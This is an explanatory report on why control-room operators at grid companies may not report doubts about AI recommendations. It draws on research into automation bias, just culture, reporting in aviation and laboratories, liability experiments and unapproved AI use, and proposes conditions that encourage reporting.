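Studies have found less evidence of automation bias among people doing their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. In those four, experts did tasks that matched their work. Three studies with experts and realistic tasks did find the bias, but the evidence was much weaker. Several of the other studies that found it used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the result. Grid operators know their equipment and must deal with the consequences of a mistake, so they may check more carefully than the average research subject.

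People can also be too suspicious of AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), rejecting correct AI advice was more common than following incorrect advice, both in a sample of the American public and among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Only 3.9 per cent of the cadets followed incorrect advice, compared with 9.0 per cent of the public sample. The cadets' training may have protected them from automation bias, but it did not seem to make them more willing to accept correct advice. Training control-room staff only to distrust AI could lead them to reject more correct advice and file more unfounded reports, which someone would have to review.

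### Just culture and who draws the line

An operator who notices a problem may still worry about getting into trouble. Aviation usually addresses this with a just culture. EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), from the European air traffic management organisation, defines it as a culture in which people are not punished for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. A no-blame culture, taken literally, would also protect someone who switched off an alarm to sleep.

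An operator who makes the usual checks and accepts a bad plan has made an honest mistake, and so has one who refuses a sound plan because of a false meter reading. An operator who enters a false reason in the log to hide an error has been dishonest. Accepting every recommendation for a month without reading it looks negligent, but it is harder to judge if the company set a target for accepting the tool's advice and left each operator 20 seconds per recommendation. ICSI's *The essentials for a just and fair culture* (2026), a guide from a French industrial safety institute, holds that even breaking a rule isn't always blameworthy and that the company should first find out why it happened.

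Safety specialists disagree about who should decide such cases. Dekker (2009) argues in *Just culture* that who draws the line matters more than where it lies. If the manager who bought the AI tool decides, operators may expect a verdict that protects the purchase. A prosecutor would decide after an accident, when the right choice looks obvious. A committee of colleagues would understand the work better but could be too lenient with friends. EUROCONTROL has tried to narrow the gap between prosecutors and aviation experts by running joint courses for them. Its manifesto allows disclosure of a reporter's identity when the law requires it, so it promises less secrecy than some reporters may hope for.

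Companies often use a substitution test, in which they consider whether another person with the same training would have acted the same way. The test works reasonably well for mistakes that anyone could make, but badly for an operator who refuses an AI recommendation that every colleague would have accepted, because the operator fails the test even if the refusal was correct. Careless acceptance also passes the test if the whole shift has become careless. For doubts about AI, it would be fairer to ask what the operator knew at the time and whether that was a sensible reason to refuse.

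People also stay quiet for reasons that formal rules don't cover. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take personal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking a naive question. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) studied 51 teams at a US manufacturer and found that those with more psychological safety were more likely to discuss errors and seek feedback. The finding is an association, and discussing errors might itself build trust. But it suggests why a written promise not to discipline anyone may not be enough. An operator who is safe from dismissal may still not want a reputation among coworkers for being afraid of the computer.

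### Reporting in aviation and laboratories

Aviation has had protected reporting for half a century, but its workers don't all trust it equally. Norman's *Whether Report?* compared US pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance staff and dispatchers, who plan flights and share control of them with the captain. About 400 people answered a 32-question survey, and some then sat for confidential interviews of about an hour. None of the questions Norman describes concerned AI.

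Pilots and dispatchers had better experiences with reporting than maintenance staff and controllers. After a pilot's report, the airline might offer a debriefing or simulator time, and it often corrected its own procedures. Almost all maintenance staff and controllers said their programmes offered little help of this kind. The responses their reports did receive were often punishments or felt like punishments.

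Norman estimates that maintenance staff under-report by about 96 per cent, controllers by 50 per cent and dispatchers by 32 per cent. The estimates start from the average number of reports that each group sent to ASRS per month in 2022 and adjust for the size of the group:

| Group | Reports to ASRS per month | Estimated under-reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 4,732 | No estimate |
| Air traffic controllers | 384 | About 50% |
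| Maintenance staff | 207 | About 96% |
| Dispatchers | 160 | About 32% |

These figures are rough. The method seems to treat the pilots' rate as normal, but mechanics and pilots don't encounter the same number of reportable events. Many controllers can also report through a separate programme, so ASRS may miss some of their reports. The survey was open to anyone in the industry, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. The large gap for maintenance staff is probably real, but the figures don't establish that 96 of every 100 events go unreported.

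Two features of aircraft maintenance may explain some of the silence. More than 30 technicians can work on one aircraft during heavy maintenance, but a single person certifies that it is fit to fly. Airlines also outsource more than half of the work, so a contractor who admits a problem may fear losing the contract. A control room could create the same pressure if it makes one supervisor answerable for every accepted AI recommendation, or if it relies on contract staff, whom ICSI considers particularly exposed because they depend on the client for work.

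Fear doesn't fully explain whether staff report. Controllers gave their organisations low scores for just culture but were more willing to report than those scores would suggest. They may report out of professional duty, or because someone else will probably notice the event anyway. The second reason is weaker for an operator who refuses an AI recommendation, because often nobody else knows that anything was wrong.

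Vijayan (2025), in *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, interviewed 15 laboratory workers and five aviation workers. Twelve of the laboratory workers said their organisation had a reporting system that staff used only for serious incidents. Two others worked where managers encouraged reports, and one had no reporting system. The twelve weighed up each incident privately before deciding whether to report it. Their reasons for silence included blame, complicated paperwork, fear of losing their jobs, a target of zero incidents, and the expectation that a report would only produce more rules.

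In one case, vials burst while a worker without safety goggles was retrieving HIV samples, and drops got into the worker's eyes. The worker hesitated to tell even the supervisor for fear of a scolding, and a colleague had to insist. If people can hesitate to report when their own health is at stake, they can easily say nothing about a switching plan they refused and that did no harm.

All five aviation workers said the law required their industry to have a just culture. The contrast with laboratories is striking, but the evidence for it is not very strong. Vijayan recruited everyone from personal contacts, and asked the laboratory workers whether people feared reporting but the aviation workers how organisations could deal with that fear. The five aviation workers came from cockpits and air traffic control, so they included no maintenance staff, one of the two groups with poorer experiences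 in Norman's much larger US survey.

### Fear and futility

Some people stay silent because they fear the consequences of speaking, and others because they expect nothing to change. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting, finance and the media. Of these, 85 per cent had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. About a quarter mentioned futility as a reason, and slightly fewer mentioned retaliation or punishment. A more common worry was being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. The sample is small and includes no control-room staff, but it shows that the expectation that nothing will change can matter about as much as the fear of punishment.

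Larger surveys show how widespread silence is but do not separate its causes. Between 2020 and 2025, as part of its assessments of industrial companies, ICSI asked 80,000 people to respond to the statement that incidents that could have led to a serious injury sometimes go unreported. Twenty-four per cent answered that this happened often or very often. Respondents were describing their workplace in general, so the figure is not the share of incidents that go unreported.

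Drawing on its work with companies, ICSI attributes silence to both fear and a sense of futility. Staff fear automatic discipline and unpredictable reactions. They also conclude that reporting is pointless when they hear nothing after a report or see managers tolerating dangerous habits. Managers can add to the problem by filtering what they pass upwards. The guide describes "watermelon indicators", which are green on the outside and red on the inside. A 99 per cent acceptance rate for an AI tool's recommendations could easily hide unreported doubts in this way.

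The distinction matters because the remedies differ. In this invented example, 100 operators each have a doubt worth reporting:

| Why they would stay silent | Operators | Report if the company removes only fear | Report if it removes only futility | Report if it removes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reason; they report already | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Fear only | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Futility only | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
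| Both | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total reports | 100 | 50 | 60 | 100 |

A company that promises protection but never answers its reports would hear from half of these operators. Its managers might believe that staff had no further concerns, since everyone was free to speak. The 20 operators with both reasons for silence won't respond to either remedy alone, so a company that tries one at a time may underestimate what the two would achieve together.

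The best evidence on feedback again comes from Norman. All four groups said that a lack of feedback strongly discouraged them from reporting. Interviewees compared the process to a black hole, and some had memorised the automatic email they would receive. People who thought well of their organisation's just culture were much less frustrated by the missing feedback, perhaps because they trusted that somebody was dealing with the report. But this is a pattern in survey answers. To measure the effect of feedback properly, a company would have to answer some reports promptly and others slowly, then compare how often the people who filed them reported again.

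People who get no answer may start investigating for themselves. One controller told Norman that he retrieved the recordings and reviewed an event before he reported it, because he didn't trust the review committee to send him its findings. A grid operator could similarly keep a private list of evenings when the AI forecast was too low. The list would make that operator better at the job, but the next shift and the supplier would learn nothing from it. Operators may also expect little of new tools because of earlier software. Svensson found that the way companies had introduced past tools left operators unsure whether new ones would work.

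### Blame for refusing and for following

An operator may also worry that if they reject a recommendation that turns out to be right, they will take the blame alone, without being able to point to the tool as they could after following bad advice. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this worry is reasonable, at least for doctors.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults, acting as mock jurors, to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions of the case, an AI tool had found the problem and the radiologist had disagreed. In others, the tool had missed it too. The table gives the approximate share of jurors who decided the radiologist had breached the duty of care.

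| | No AI used | AI also missed it | AI found it, radiologist disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% |

The patient suffered the same harm in every version, but participants blamed the radiologist clearly more for rejecting sound advice than for agreeing with bad advice. Radiologists who agreed with the AI received no less blame, or only slightly less, than those who didn't use AI, so the difference came mainly from extra blame for disagreeing. Participants who were told how often the tool raised false alarms blamed the radiologist less for disagreeing. A grid company that keeps good records of its tool's errors could give an operator a similar defence.

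In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, accepting the advice reduced the doctor's liability. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care brought no similar reduction. An operator who rejects an AI plan and follows the written procedure may therefore be less protected from criticism than they expect.

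Both experiments tested how members of the public judge doctors, not how engineers judge operators. A manager who knows the grid might understand a refusal better than a juror would, or might judge it more harshly because they approved the tool. An operator is also more likely to face an internal review than a jury. Still, even operators who haven't read the research may suspect that refusing is the riskier choice for them personally.

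The rule for refusing a single recommendation can show what this does to their decisions. Let *p* again be the chance that the recommendation is wrong. Let *F* be the blame for following bad advice and *J* the blame for rejecting good advice. An operator who cares only about avoiding blame will refuse when:

p > J / (F + J)

If rejecting good advice brings three times as much blame as following bad advice, an operator who cares only about avoiding blame will refuse advice only when the tool is more than 75 per cent likely to be wrong. In the earlier example of a tool that wanted to cancel a €20,000 precaution, the operator should have refused if that likelihood was above 10 per cent. Between those two figures, the operator would protect themselves by accepting advice that the company would want them to refuse. In practice, operators also care about the grid, so most would probably start refusing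 somewhere between 10 and 75 per cent.

Companies still have reason to hold operators responsible. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, while having to comply with a procedure did not have the same effect. Working in teams did not help people notice what the automation had failed to flag, perhaps because each person assumed that someone else had checked. Requiring a second person to sign off on an AI recommendation could therefore add less safety than it seems to.

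Holding operators accountable for how they decide reconciles this with just culture. A supervisor can fairly ask what an operator looked at before accepting or refusing a plan. The answer can be good or bad whether or not the decision turned out to be right. But if the supervisor asks only after a refusal, operators will soon notice that they can avoid the conversation by accepting.

### Unapproved tools

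Staff may also stay silent because their report would reveal that they had broken a rule. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. They asked about "shadow AI", AI that staff use without the organisation's approval. Leaders at 26 of the 27 organisations had seen it, and the other organisation had blocked unapproved tools early. One leader estimated that 80 or 90 per cent of people used shadow AI.

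Most of this use was ordinary office work, such as asking public chatbots to draft reports, summarise regulations or help with code. The interviewees had seen no unapproved AI agents and no use in safety-critical work. But they were executives, managers and technical leaders, who could describe only what they knew about. None were control-room operators, who might have given a different account, for example of quiet night shifts.

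Office work and operations aren't always separate. Some staff had uploaded engineering drawings to public tools, and others had used AI to write training materials. An error in those materials could reach an operator who had never used a chatbot. Suppliers had also switched on AI features in approved software before the organisation assessed those features, so an employee could use unapproved AI without realising it.

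Suppose an operator pastes an unfamiliar alarm message into a public chatbot, gets a confident but wrong explanation, and notices the error in time. Reporting the error would warn colleagues who may be doing the same, but it would also reveal to the company that the operator used a forbidden tool and perhaps disclosed details of the grid. The operator therefore has an obvious reason to say nothing. This is an inference, since Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied unapproved use, not whether people report wrong answers.

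The usual protections are a poor fit for an operator who knowingly broke the rules by using an unapproved tool and could now report its wrong answer. Just culture excludes wilful violations, and a waiver like the FAA's covers only inadvertent ones. A company could promise that nobody will be disciplined merely because a report of a wrong answer reveals that they used an unapproved tool. It would still need an exception for someone who deliberately leaked secrets, and it would have to deal with any grid details that had left the company.

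Several of the Australian organisations already respond to breaches with training and guidance, because the staff involved usually meant well. Operators need to know this before they decide whether to report. Interviewees warned that heavy restrictions might push staff towards their own phones, where the company can see neither the tool nor its mistakes. Many organisations preferred to offer an approved alternative. This should also help with reporting, because an operator who gets a bad answer from an approved tool can report it without admitting to a breach.

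### What a company can provide

The evidence supports five practical conditions, though not equally. They are time, training, a named receiver, protection and a reply.

Some experimental evidence supports making reports quick. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when the correction took extra effort. Labelling data is very different from running a grid, and correcting an answer isn't the same as reporting it, but the laboratory workers' complaints about paperwork also suggest that extra effort discourages reporting. Giving operators paid time after a shift to complete a report is also sensible, though this suggestion is based on judgement.

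Measured evidence also supports training, provided that it goes beyond warnings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by the proportions of dark and light cells, and the AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. On those images, the error rate was 4 per cent for people without AI, 35 per cent for people with AI, and 32 per cent for people with AI who had been warned that it could be wrong. The warning made more difference in a later phase, when the error rate was 15 per cent for people who had received it, 24 per cent for those who hadn't, and 6 per cent for the unassisted group.

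Stein reports from aviation that training reduces automation bias more when operators experience deliberately introduced failures than when they only hear that failures are possible, although some bias remains. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends training on cases where the answer is known to be wrong, though this is expert opinion. A grid company could put saved cases like line 12 into its simulator, but it should mix them with sound recommendations so that operators practise telling the two apart and don't just learn to refuse.

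The case for naming a person to receive reports is based on expert opinion. ICSI advises that the people who analyse a report should ideally have no authority over the person who sent it. Naming one such person, with a deputy for nights and holidays, would mean operators did not have to guess who handles doubts about AI. It might also make reporting feel less futile, since operators would know whom to ask about progress. None of the studies described above measured whether naming a receiver increases reporting.

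The evidence for protecting staff who report comes from surveys and interviews, not experiments. Norman and Vijayan both link silence to punishment or the fear of it, though the controllers Norman studied sometimes reported without much trust. For AI, the most important protection may be ensuring that staff with speed or volume targets can override a system without harming their careers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes this, again as expert opinion. In a control room, that would mean keeping the rate at which staff accept AI recommendations out of appraisals, bonuses and shift assignments.

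Norman's survey provides similar support for replying to reports, but the best deadline is a matter of opinion. ICSI suggests responding to minor everyday problems within 48 hours. Finding a fault in an AI model can take weeks, so the first reply might only say who is handling the case and whether the tool is still in use. Staff may take a long time to believe that the replies will continue. One laboratory supervisor told Vijayan that the team took two or three years to stop seeing incident reports as negative.
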